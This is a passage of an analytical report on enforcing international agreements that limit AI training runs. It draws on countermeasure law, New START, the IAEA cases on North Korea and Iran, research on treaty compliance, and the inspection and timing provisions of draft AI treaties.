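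The response must also be proportionate. In 1978 France refused to let Pan Am change to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast to Paris, and the United States ordered a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The halt would have cost the French side more, but the arbitrators accepted it because the dispute also involved a principle that mattered to American aviation policy. In a later case, Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube and Czechoslovakia diverted the river. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had no legal justification for abandoning the project, but that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a shared river.

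A state can respond in a different field from the breach, but the commission notes that a response in the same field is more likely to be proportionate. This is a problem for AI because the most obvious response in kind to a prohibited training run is another prohibited run, and a countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the violator. If Party B answered Party A's run with its own, it would break its promise to every other party and produce a model that nobody could undo. To do this lawfully, Party B would have to suspend the treaty.

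In the invented case, the run crossed the limit around 15 March. Unless the treaty also prohibited starting such a run without approval, Party B had no breach to respond to before then. It could have made its demand and given notice that day, and the next day stopped sending Party A some technical data that the treaty required it to share. That would have been 11 days before the run ended and much sooner than the treaty's bodies acted. But Party A might gladly have given up the data to get the model.

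Party B would also have acted at its own risk, because its countermeasure would itself have been a breach if the data centre really had been serving customers. A state is not automatically responsible for what a private company does, so the treaty must oblige each party to prevent unapproved runs in its territory. Otherwise a government could disown the company, and the other parties would have no breach by that state to justify countermeasures.

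### New START

The United States used countermeasures against Russia in the last years of New START, the treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries also exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when missiles moved, and met at least twice a year in a Bilateral Consultative Commission. By February 2023 they had completed 328 inspections and sent more than 25,000 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

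The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States gave notice of a new inspection on 8 August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites, arguing that American travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out. The United States replied that the exemption clause covered only specific problems at specific sites. The treaty's commission was due to discuss the dispute in Cairo that November, but Russia called off the session shortly beforehand. Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START* explains that the treaty's protocol required a session within 45 days of the requested date, but Russia refused to reschedule. The commission had only two members and could not meet without both.

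In January 2023 the United States found Russia non-compliant over the inspections and the commission. President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending the treaty but not withdrawing from it, and a week later Russia stopped sending most of the data. Its foreign ministry accused the United States of a material breach and argued that the American attempt to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia was a fundamental change of circumstances since the treaty was signed.

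The second argument looks weak. Under the Vienna Convention, a change of circumstances must radically transform the obligations a party still has to perform, and hostility over Ukraine did not change what it took to count warheads. The United States called the suspension invalid and proposed an emergency session of the commission, which Russia promptly rejected. The treaty did not empower any judge or arbitrator to settle the dispute.

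*U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (US State Department, 2023) sets out the four countermeasures the United States then took.

| From | What the United States stopped doing | What Russia had already done |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | Sending its twice-yearly data | Withheld its own data |
| 1 June 2023 | Sending notifications about the status and location of missiles and launchers | Stopped its own on 28 February |
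| 1 June 2023 | Admitting inspectors, whose visas it revoked | Refused a US inspection in August 2022 |
| 1 June 2023 | Providing flight data from missile tests | Refused to meet to agree which tests to cover |

The United States followed the rules closely. It gave notice, matched each step to a Russian breach, offered to reverse every step and kept to the warhead limit. In May 2023 it published some of the totals it had withheld. Russia still did not return to compliance, and it never resumed inspections. In talks just before the June measures, Russia "refused to change their current course", according to an official quoted in Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*.

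Copying the other side's breach is easy to defend in law, but here it gave Russia little incentive to comply. Russia had already decided it could do without inspections, so it lost little when the United States stopped them too. The countermeasures also left both sides knowing less about each other's forces. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, gave 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limit in 2024, but that it may have exceeded it slightly at times. Inspections could have made the department more certain, but not completely certain.

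The United States continued one form of cooperation, notifying Russia of missile launches, because a separate 1988 agreement required it. Governments could likewise set up a channel for AI incidents under its own agreement, so that a dispute about compute limits would not shut the channel down.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. DiNanno said in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control* (2026) that it allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year, but Trump did not accept (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026). In the same speech, DiNanno cited "serial Russian violations" as one reason to seek a different arrangement (AFP, *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China*, 2026). He also objected that the treaty had left out Russia's tactical nuclear weapons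 (Arms Control Today, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). In October 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was still no bilateral dialogue on the subject, Vedomosti reported.

### North Korea, 1993

When a treaty's members cannot resolve a breach themselves, they can turn to the Security Council. Under the IAEA's statute, its board reports non-compliance to the Council. If the Council finds a threat to peace, it can authorise force or order every country to apply sanctions. It can also call for provisional measures without first deciding who is right. Any of these decisions needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.

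In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that samples of North Korea's plutonium did not match the country's account of how it had produced the material. The agency suspected that two sites held nuclear waste that could reveal the truth, but North Korea would not let inspectors examine the sites.

| Date in 1993 | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | The IAEA's head requests a special inspection of the two sites | |
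| 25 February | The board calls on North Korea to allow it | 16 |
| 12 March | North Korea announces that it will leave the NPT in three months | 15 |
| 1 April | The board finds non-compliance and reports it to the Council | 20 |
| 11 May | The Council adopts Resolution 825 | 40 |

The process took 91 days, which was quick for a referral but more than three times as long as the hypothetical training run. China abstained, which let the resolution pass, but the text only urged North Korea to comply and imposed no sanctions. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, although the special inspection never took place. The resolution may have helped bring about the suspension, but the direct talks probably mattered more.

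North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, and the IAEA's board reported it to the Council a month later. The Council did not impose sanctions until 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. By then the breach was complete, and sanctions could only punish it or slow further weapons development.

### Iran, 2002 to 2006

Iran's case moved more slowly. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak.

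| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2002 | The group reveals the sites | |
| 26 November 2003 | The IAEA's board deplores Iran's past failures to report but makes no non-compliance finding | 469 |
| 24 September 2005 | The board finds Iran in non-compliance | 668 |
| 4 February 2006 | The board votes to report Iran to the Council | 133 |
| 31 July 2006 | The Council orders Iran to stop enriching uranium | 177 |
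| 23 December 2006 | The Council imposes sanctions | 145 |

Sanctions came 1,592 days after the disclosure, and more than 70 per cent of that time passed before the board made its finding. Much of this delay was deliberate, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want a referral to ruin the talks. Iran agreed in October 2003 to suspend enrichment, and the board made its finding only after Iran resumed converting uranium, the step before enrichment, in August 2005.

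The delay was therefore not simply a failure, because waiting does much less harm while the disputed activity has stopped. An AI council could tolerate months of negotiation if the suspected cluster was switched off and inspectors could confirm it, but not while a training run continued.

### The June 2025 finding

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance again, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. The main ground was that Iran had failed since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. The board did not refer the case to the Council that day. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military targets early the next morning, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June.

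The timing does not show that the finding caused the strikes. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had originally planned the operation for April. The vote may have affected the date or made the attack easier to justify, but the public evidence does not establish either. A finding of non-compliance gives no state a legal right to use force, which the UN Charter allows only in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation.

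Iranian officials nevertheless accused the IAEA of preparing the way for the attack, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation with it. The European governments restored UN sanctions that September through snapback, but by then inspectors had lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Governments that expect a finding to lead to an attack have a strong reason to keep inspectors out before one is made. An AI council could reduce this fear a little by specifying in each decision which responses the treaty allows, but it could not stop a government that had already decided to attack.

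### Why the veto matters more for AI

The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are both permanent members of the Security Council. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment in a case it had lost to Nicaragua, and in February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution demanding that it withdraw from Ukraine. Eleven members voted for each resolution.

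A permanent member can also use its veto to protect an ally. The Security Council was able to sanction Iran and North Korea in 2006 because all five permanent members supported the sanctions. Referral could therefore work if a small state with no powerful ally hosted a secret cluster. It would be much less useful if an American or Chinese company owned the chips.

Finke therefore expects great powers to comply with an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations, unless the parties can switch off one another's computing. He adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trade with those without it. Referral could still have some effect on reputation, because it forces a violator to cast its veto in public. Since 2022, each veto has also led to a debate in the General Assembly within ten working days. The Assembly can condemn the violator but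 cannot order sanctions.

The parties could avoid the Council by agreeing in the treaty that they may withhold specific benefits from a violator. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether parties not injured by a breach could take countermeasures, because the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility leave that question open. A clause declaring that any prohibited training run injures every party would help by giving each of them grounds to respond as an injured state.

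### Telling a chip ban from ordinary rivalry

Access to chips is the most obvious benefit to withhold. If no treaty entitles the violator to buy chips, refusing to sell them is retorsion and needs no legal justification. The WTO agreements complicate this because they generally prohibit export bans, with an exception for national security. If the exporter promised access to chips in the AI treaty itself, cutting off that access would have to meet the conditions for a countermeasure.

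The political difficulty is greater. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, without any AI treaty to enforce. If it tightened those restrictions after an alleged breach, Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt that it would relax them once China complied. A countermeasure works as an incentive only if the target believes that compliance will end it. China could hardly respond in kind, because the United States does not depend on Chinese AI chips. It would probably restrict exports of something else, such as rare earths, as it did two days after Trump announced new tariffs in April 2025. Judging whether restrictions on rare earths are proportionate to restrictions on chips would be much harder than comparing two airline routes.

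The parties could reduce the confusion by recording the export controls in force when the treaty begins. A stricter control would count as a treaty response only if the government imposing it named the breach, specified what would end the control and let it expire after, say, 90 days unless the council renewed it. Governments could still impose controls for their own commercial or military reasons, but disguising them as enforcement would be harder.

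### Whether escalation ladders deter

An *escalation ladder* is an agreed list of responses, from mild to severe. War on the Rocks published an analysis of a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. They would also agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow.

The case for agreeing a ladder of responses in advance builds on Iklé's point that detection deters only if the violator expects a costly response. If a breach is certain to be detected, the expected cost is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that other governments will impose it. A $10 billion penalty with a 10 per cent chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $1 billion, while a $2 billion penalty with an 80 per cent chance has an expected cost of $1.6 billion, so the smaller penalty deters more. A ladder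 gives governments mild steps that they might take, and spares them from negotiating each response during a crisis. But it also lets a violator estimate the penalty before deciding whether to breach the agreement, and neither penalty in this example would outweigh the gain from a model worth $3 billion.

A ladder can also give a government a pretext for leaving the treaty. Russia justified suspending New START partly by accusing the United States of breaking it, and a government that wanted to leave an AI treaty could do the same. Ambiguous evidence makes this easier. The War on the Rocks analysis notes that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, the United States wanted seven, and they failed to agree on a complete ban. It warns that domestic opponents of an AI deal could use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance. They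 could also use it to demand the next step on the ladder.

Retaliation can then escalate. If each side overestimates the harm it has suffered by 20 per cent and responds in proportion to its own estimate, the response is about two and a half times its original size after five rounds (1.2^5). States may not lawfully take countermeasures against a lawful countermeasure, but this rule rarely helps because the target seldom accepts that the original countermeasure was lawful. The United States announced on 1 February 2019 that it was suspending the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles over a Russian missile that it considered prohibited. Russia suspended it the next day, and the treaty ended six months later. The "protective actions" in one draft AI agreement would carry a similar risk.

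The value of graduated responses probably depends on what triggers each step. A refused inspection or a missing report is hard to invent, so a mild response could follow automatically. A severe response should require a finding by people who do not work for the accuser. Similarly, a WTO member must get the organisation's authorisation before it retaliates. Such a process takes time, but the early steps could limit the harm in the meantime.

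Some obligations should be exempt from countermeasures. The US decision to revoke Russian inspectors' visas was proportionate, but it removed one of the ways the two sides could have rebuilt confidence. The International Law Commission confirms that states can agree to such exemptions. In an AI agreement, the duty to admit inspectors would be a good first exemption, because a violator that returns to compliance needs a way to prove it.

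## Evidence on whether compliance procedures change behaviour

Lawyers and political scientists have disagreed since the early 1990s about how to get governments to comply with treaties. One school thinks most breaches should be managed through reporting, dialogue and help, while the other argues that ambitious treaties need credible penalties. The statistical evidence somewhat favours the case for penalties, but most of it comes from treaties very unlike an AI agreement, and little of it concerns the speed of compliance procedures.

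### Breaches as problems to manage

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), the best-known account of the managerial view, assumes that states tend to keep their treaties. Officials have limited time, so they follow an existing rule instead of constantly reweighing its advantages and disadvantages. Governments also help to write the treaties they join, and many officials feel bound by law. Chayes and Chayes treat this tendency as a working assumption rather than a finding, and doubt that anyone could measure compliance in general. They ask how a statistician would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

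Chayes and Chayes offer three explanations for why states that are mostly willing to comply might still breach a treaty. First, treaty language is often ambiguous. Second, some governments lack the staff or money to comply. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their CFC consumption, and most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. Third, social and economic changes take time, so a party can fall behind without meaning to cheat. If these are the causes, the remedies are clearer rules, assistance and more transparency. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value. They also think a treaty can tolerate some non-compliance, much as American police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit.

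They expect less tolerance in security treaties, but states have put up with serious breaches even there. The 1972 treaty on anti-missile systems allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of a country, facing outwards, but the Soviet Union built a large one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. After years of talks, the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout. The talks may have succeeded partly because the United States had linked progress on further arms control to a solution, which gave the Soviet Union something to lose by refusing. The United States could wait because one radar did not amount to a working missile defence.

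The three causes do not explain every breach. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which limits air pollution in Europe, has clear wording, and its parties have not disagreed about what it means. They had enough time to meet their targets, and countries with more political capacity did not comply better.

### Why deeper treaties may need penalties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agree that most states keep most treaties, but think this is because most treaties require little of them. They imagine a school board member who supports cutting an orchestra's rehearsals and hears very few mistakes at its concerts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to make, and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

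A treaty's *depth* is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, many Cold War agreements were shallow. The SALT II agreement of 1979 limited missile launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

Downs and colleagues use a simple model to show why depth should matter. Without a treaty, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. Under the treaty both charge less, but either could gain for one period by cheating before the other retaliated with higher tariffs. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the value of the treaty, so retaliation must last longer to deter cheating. In the model, two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter it on a cut of more than about 37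 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs.

The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. When governments made much deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also strengthened enforcement. A country could previously block a ruling against itself, but a WTO ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was ambitious for its time, and several parties cheated. The Japanese cruiser Atago was 20 per cent over its announced size, which is hard to blame on ambiguity or lack of capacity. The case of two American aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons over the limit is less clear, because the United States relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack.

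The treaties from the end of the Cold War are a bigger problem for the theory. They eliminated intermediate-range missiles and made large cuts in conventional forces and long-range nuclear weapons, without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties may be shallower than they look, because their depth is measured against the behaviour of a political system that no longer exists. They may be right, but depth always depends on a guess about what would have happened without the treaty, so either side can reclassify a treaty that doesn't fit its view.

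### Predictions for an AI agreement

Under the managerial theory, most breaches of an AI agreement would come from late chip registers, regulators who cannot audit a data centre, and honest disputes over what counts as a single training run. Better definitions and technical help would solve many of these. Transparency would also deter some deliberate cheating, since a government gains less from a run that others will probably discover. But this deterrent is much weaker if others are likely to discover the run only after it has ended.

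The enforcement theory predicts that compliance will depend on how much parties must give up to stay within the limit. If the treaty allows every training run that companies are planning, parties will comply without penalties. If it requires a government to give up a large military or commercial lead, some parties will cheat unless they expect to lose more than they gain, and others will refuse to join. Negotiators who cannot agree on penalties will probably settle for a lenient limit. Full compliance in the first few years would therefore be poor evidence that the compliance procedures work.

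An agreement on AI may be harder to enforce than one in the tariff model, where a cheat gains for one period and the victim can then retaliate. In *Punishment provisions*, Koremenos (2016) quotes Charles Lipson's 1984 argument that stable cooperation on security is unlikely because one side can gain an immediate and overwhelming advantage by breaking its word. Lipson thought that most economic issues lacked this danger. If a prohibited AI model gave its owner such an advantage, the other parties would have to stop the training run, because they might be unable to impose a penalty afterwards.

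### What 224 evaluations found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is an attempt to combine all the quantitative research on what treaties achieve. The team screened 24,096 records from 11 databases, as Steven Hoffman explained on Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 evaluations. Only about 82 gave enough detail to pool, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier. That is a small fraction of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist.

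*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. In these last five fields, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were associated with greater effects, but mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency were not.

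This result is weaker evidence against the managerial school, which favours transparency among other tools, than it first seems. Sanctions depend on first finding a breach, so treaties with sanctions usually have some oversight too. The comparison may therefore show only that oversight achieves little by itself. The study also used a broad definition of enforcement. Its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" as enforcement alongside fines and legal penalties, but naming a party that has not reported is also a routine part of managerial procedures like the Montreal Protocol's.

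The researchers converted results to Z-statistics so that they could compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, so it depends on the precision of the estimate as well as the size of the effect. A 1 per cent improvement with a standard error of 0.2 points gives a Z of 5, while a 20 per cent improvement with a standard error of 10 points gives a Z of 2. Negotiators therefore cannot use the synthesis to estimate how many breaches a sanctions clause would prevent. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that a null result can mean that nobody has studied the treaties rigorously enough.

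One finding is more favourable to the managerial school. Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour more than the legal process that follows. This is plausible, but governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

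### What negotiators put in treaties

Koremenos has better data on how states design agreements, but not on whether they obey them. *What's Left Out and Why?* (Koremenos 2012) uses a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection: 103 on economics, 47 on security, 43 on the environment and 41 on human rights. At least two trained people coded each text separately. At an earlier stage of the project, coders disagreed on about 4 per cent of the questions on average (*The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos 2009). The table combines the 2012 figures with those from *(Re)discovering the continent* and *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, two chapters of her 2016 book.

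| Provision | Share of agreements |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 70% |
| Monitoring | Just over half |
| Dispute settlement | About half |
| Punishment | 33% |
| Escape clause, which excuses a party in special circumstances | 19% |
| Assistance for parties that have difficulty complying | 3% |

Punishment clauses appear in 46 per cent of economic agreements and 44 per cent of human rights agreements, but in only 17 per cent of security agreements and 9 per cent of environmental ones. Just six agreements provide for assistance, one of the managerial school's main tools.

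Koremenos argues that states usually include penalties in an agreement when they could gain by cheating. Where a penalty seems necessary but is missing, as in the NPT, she suggests that the parties may expect to punish violators informally. This seems right for the NPT, but the argument is hard to test without separate evidence of informal punishment, because both the presence and the absence of a penalty clause can be taken as a sign that violators will be punished.

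Coding treaties from their text alone also produces some odd results. The Biological Weapons Convention counts as having a punishment clause because a party can complain to the Security Council, while the NPT counts as having none. In practice, the Council has imposed sanctions over two nuclear programmes but rejected the investigation Russia proposed under the biological convention. The Montreal Protocol counts as offering assistance but no punishment, because its text left the compliance procedure for the parties to design later. They have since used that procedure to suspend North Korea's trade.

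### Selection can mislead in both directions

States choose which treaties have compliance procedures, so comparing treaties with and without them can be badly misleading. Suppose that without strong procedures, states would break 10 per cent of easy commitments and 40 per cent of hard ones, and that strong procedures always halve the rate of breaches. If states adopted strong procedures only for hard commitments, the breach rate would be 20 per cent with them and 10 per cent without, so the procedures would appear to increase breaches.

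| Where states write strong procedures | Breaches with strong procedures | Breaches with weak procedures | Apparent effect of strong procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy commitments, which they expect to keep | 5% | 40% | Breaches fall by seven-eighths |
| Hard commitments, where they expect breaches | 20% | 10% | Breaches double |

The evidence is probably biased in both directions. A government with nothing to hide accepts inspectors more readily, which makes strong procedures look better than they are. But if Koremenos is right that negotiators add penalties where governments would gain by cheating, penalties will look worse than they are. Hoffman and colleagues' result could therefore overstate or understate the effect of enforcement. It may also rest on few cases, since only 12 of the 90 environmental and security agreements in Koremenos's sample had a punishment clause.

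Governments also choose which treaties to join. In Hoffman and colleagues' synthesis, the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful effects of any treaty, including increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman think repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit because they face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, part of the apparent harm may come from the kind of government that signs. An AI agreement could likewise attract governments that don't intend to comply if it offered members access to advanced chips but rarely checked how they used them.

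The data do not include treaties that negotiators never concluded. These may be the most important cases for AI, because states that cannot agree on penalties may never sign a strict limit on training.

### Does a faster response work better?

None of these works tests whether a faster finding or an interim measure brings a faster return to compliance. Hoffman and colleagues compared kinds of mechanism but not how long each took. Koremenos found that more than half of the agreements with formal dispute procedures set time limits. This suggests that negotiators worry about delay, but it doesn't show that deadlines help.

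Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether acting quickly improves compliance. Mexico improved its plan to protect the totoaba 17 days after CITES announced a suspension, whereas Syria's suspension came four years after the attacks and outlasted the government responsible. But Mexico only had to rewrite a plan, while the Assad government would have had to give up weapons it was using. An easy case can produce both a quick decision and quick compliance, so the contrast does not show that speed made the difference. Other early responses achieved less. The parties to the Montreal Protocol acted before Russia's breach began, but Russia still finished five years late. The United States started withholding its New START data about a month after Russia did, and Russia never resumed its own reports.

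The WTO reform is not a clean test either, because it set deadlines for panels but also made retaliation almost automatic, and nobody can tell from the reform alone which change mattered more. Trade suspensions under CITES might provide better evidence. With dozens of suspensions to study, a researcher could compare how long the committee took to act with how long each country took to comply, separating cases of missing reports from harder problems such as organised trafficking.

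The theoretical case for speed is stronger. Suppose a breach earns a government *g* a month until others respond after *T* months, and costs it *L* a month from then on. If the government values each month at a fraction *d* of the month before, its total gain is *g*(1 − *d*^*T*)/(1 − *d*) and its total loss is *Ld*^*T*/(1 − *d*). The breach does not pay if

*L*/*g* ≥ 1/*d*^*T* − 1.

With *d* = 0.95, a response after one month deters the breach if the monthly penalty is at least 5 per cent of the monthly gain. If the response comes after twelve months, the penalty must be at least 85 per cent of the gain, about 16 times as much. A discount of 5 per cent a month is steep, but at 1 per cent the penalty needed after twelve months is still about 13 times the penalty needed after one.

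The formula assumes that the gain stops when the response begins, so it does not apply to a finished AI model that its owner can still use. It also covers only deterrence, so it cannot show that a government already in breach will return to compliance sooner.

### How far the lessons apply to AI companies

Compliance procedures have worked best in trade, but trade is a poor comparison for AI. A tariff is easier to reverse than a finished training run. The injured country in a trade dispute can also respond with its own tariffs, and exporters in the offending country who would suffer from them then press their government to comply. After a prohibited training run, few companies outside the AI industry might lose enough to complain.

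Environmental treaties are a closer comparison in one respect, because governments have to change what companies do. But the problems they address vary greatly in difficulty. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, calls a problem "benign" when the parties' preferences match and "malign" as they diverge. Some researchers class ozone depletion as benign for the European Community. The main CFC producers expected to sell the substitutes, and some economists think the Montreal Protocol largely formalised cuts that polluters were already willing to make. AI developers have no obvious substitute to sell if a treaty stops them from training larger models. Limiting AI would be a malign problem as long as the leading country expected to lose its advantage, though a serious accident could bring governments' preferences closer together.

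Arms control involves similar stakes, but governments own the weapons. Chayes and Chayes point out that only states test nuclear weapons, so any government can comply with a ban on atmospheric tests by not testing. To cut sulphur emissions, a government has to control power stations and drivers. Frontier AI currently looks more like sulphur emissions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) finds that most proposals would regulate the development of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and private companies train most such models.

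Even capable governments can fail to control companies. Iraq's secret nuclear programme obtained supplies from companies in the United States and West Germany, whose governments were presumably willing and able to control such exports. When a company deceives its own government, clearer rules, technical help and domestic fines may be enough, as the managerial theory suggests. But if the government is protecting the company, the problem is much more like arms control, where procedures have often failed against powerful states.

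The rules on oil tankers may be the most useful precedent for controlling companies through a treaty. From the 1950s, international rules limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but a captain far from shore could easily ignore them. In 1978 governments agreed that new crude-oil tankers above 20,000 tonnes must also carry ballast water in separate tanks, to keep it from mixing with oil. The tanks were expensive, yet nearly all owners complied. An owner could hardly hide a missing tank from the shipbuilder, the insurer or the company that certified the ship, and foreign ports could detain a ship without the right papers.

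An AI agreement could similarly require checks by chip makers, cloud companies and insurers before a large cluster starts operating. These checks would avoid some of the delay in proving a breach afterwards and would not depend entirely on the developer's honesty. But unlike a tanker, which has to call at foreign ports to earn money, a data centre never has to leave the country whose government may be protecting it.

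## What draft AI agreements provide

Because data centres never leave home, the authors of draft AI agreements would send foreign inspectors to them.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the limit in the invented case, and require permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used about three times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because they expect models below it to be safe with 2025 methods and wanted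 a margin in case methods improve.

Two months earlier, in September 2025, the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a multilateral version with the same limits and mostly the same deadlines. Its drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) offers a much shorter text that also bans runs above 10^24 operations but leaves inspections to later negotiation.

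| | Bilateral draft (Scher and colleagues) | Multilateral draft (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular meetings | None before the three-yearly review | Annual conference | Annual conference |
| Reporting | Chip register within 120 days, then every 90 days | Same | Parties report large concentrations of chips, at no set interval |
| Permission for runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing, with no deadline | 30 days' silence counts as approval, unless the agency asks for more time | National regulators set the conditions |
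| Clarification | Acknowledge within 36 hours, explain within 5 days | Same | Negotiation, with no deadline |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Consensus of the council, then access within 24 hours | Majority of the council, then access within 24 hours | To be negotiated |
| Interim powers | Orders to pause a run, and emergency changes to limits that last 30 days | Same | National plans for halting a run |
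| Voting | Consensus of the United States and China | Majority of a 15-member council for most decisions | Not specified |
| Review | Every three years | Every three years | At least yearly |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |

The two 2025 drafts differ mainly in who decides. In the bilateral draft, the United States and China are the only members of the executive council at first, and they can amend the agreement for all parties if they both agree. The other parties can recommend amendments but have no vote. The stated rationale is that involving fewer governments in each change keeps the agreement flexible. This is probably true, but the arrangement would also let two governments rewrite every other member's obligations, and a member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice. In the multilateral draft, by contrast, any single party can block an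 amendment.

Miotti's draft requires each party to test its emergency plan at regular intervals, to show that it could stop a training run before or immediately after the run crossed the limit. This is a useful duty that neither later text includes. A regulator that has never switched off a large cluster may not know whom to call, and a drill could reveal this before the regulator has to carry out a council order.

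### Finding the chips

The 2025 drafts start with hardware because inspectors can monitor only the clusters they know about. Parties must register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) and move it into a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Because the register is updated only every 90 days, parties must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

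Scher and colleagues suggest finding the largest clusters first, on a timetable that closely follows how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the training limit.

| Cluster size (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

This is a sensible use of the timely-response condition, because a small cluster can do little in three months of hiding. However, the timetable conflicts with the draft's article on registration, which gives parties 120 days to declare clusters of every size. The timetable also fails for the largest sites, since 100,000 chips could reach the limit in about three hours. But according to the paper, those sites are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies probably already know where most of them are.

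Smuggled chips are a bigger problem. By one estimate, between 100,000 and one million smuggled H100s have reached China. Even the lower figure would be enough for ten clusters of 10,000 chips, and sales records would not show who has them.

### A run that takes less than three days

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training. If 10,000 of them work at 40 per cent of that speed, they perform

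10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 operations a second.

They reach 10^24 operations after about 70 hours, or 2.9 days. The paper's figure of 1.2 days assumes 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on this chip. At the speed that gives 2.9 days, 100,000 chips would take seven hours.

Suppose Party A hides the 10,000 chips at an undeclared site, and Party B notices them 12 hours after the run begins. The table follows the bilateral draft's complaint procedure, on the assumption that Party A uses all the time it is allowed and everyone else acts instantly.

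| Step | Deadline in the draft | Hour of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Party B notifies Party A, the council and the head of the technical body | None | 12 |
| Party A acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | 48 |
| *The run reaches the limit* | | *70* |
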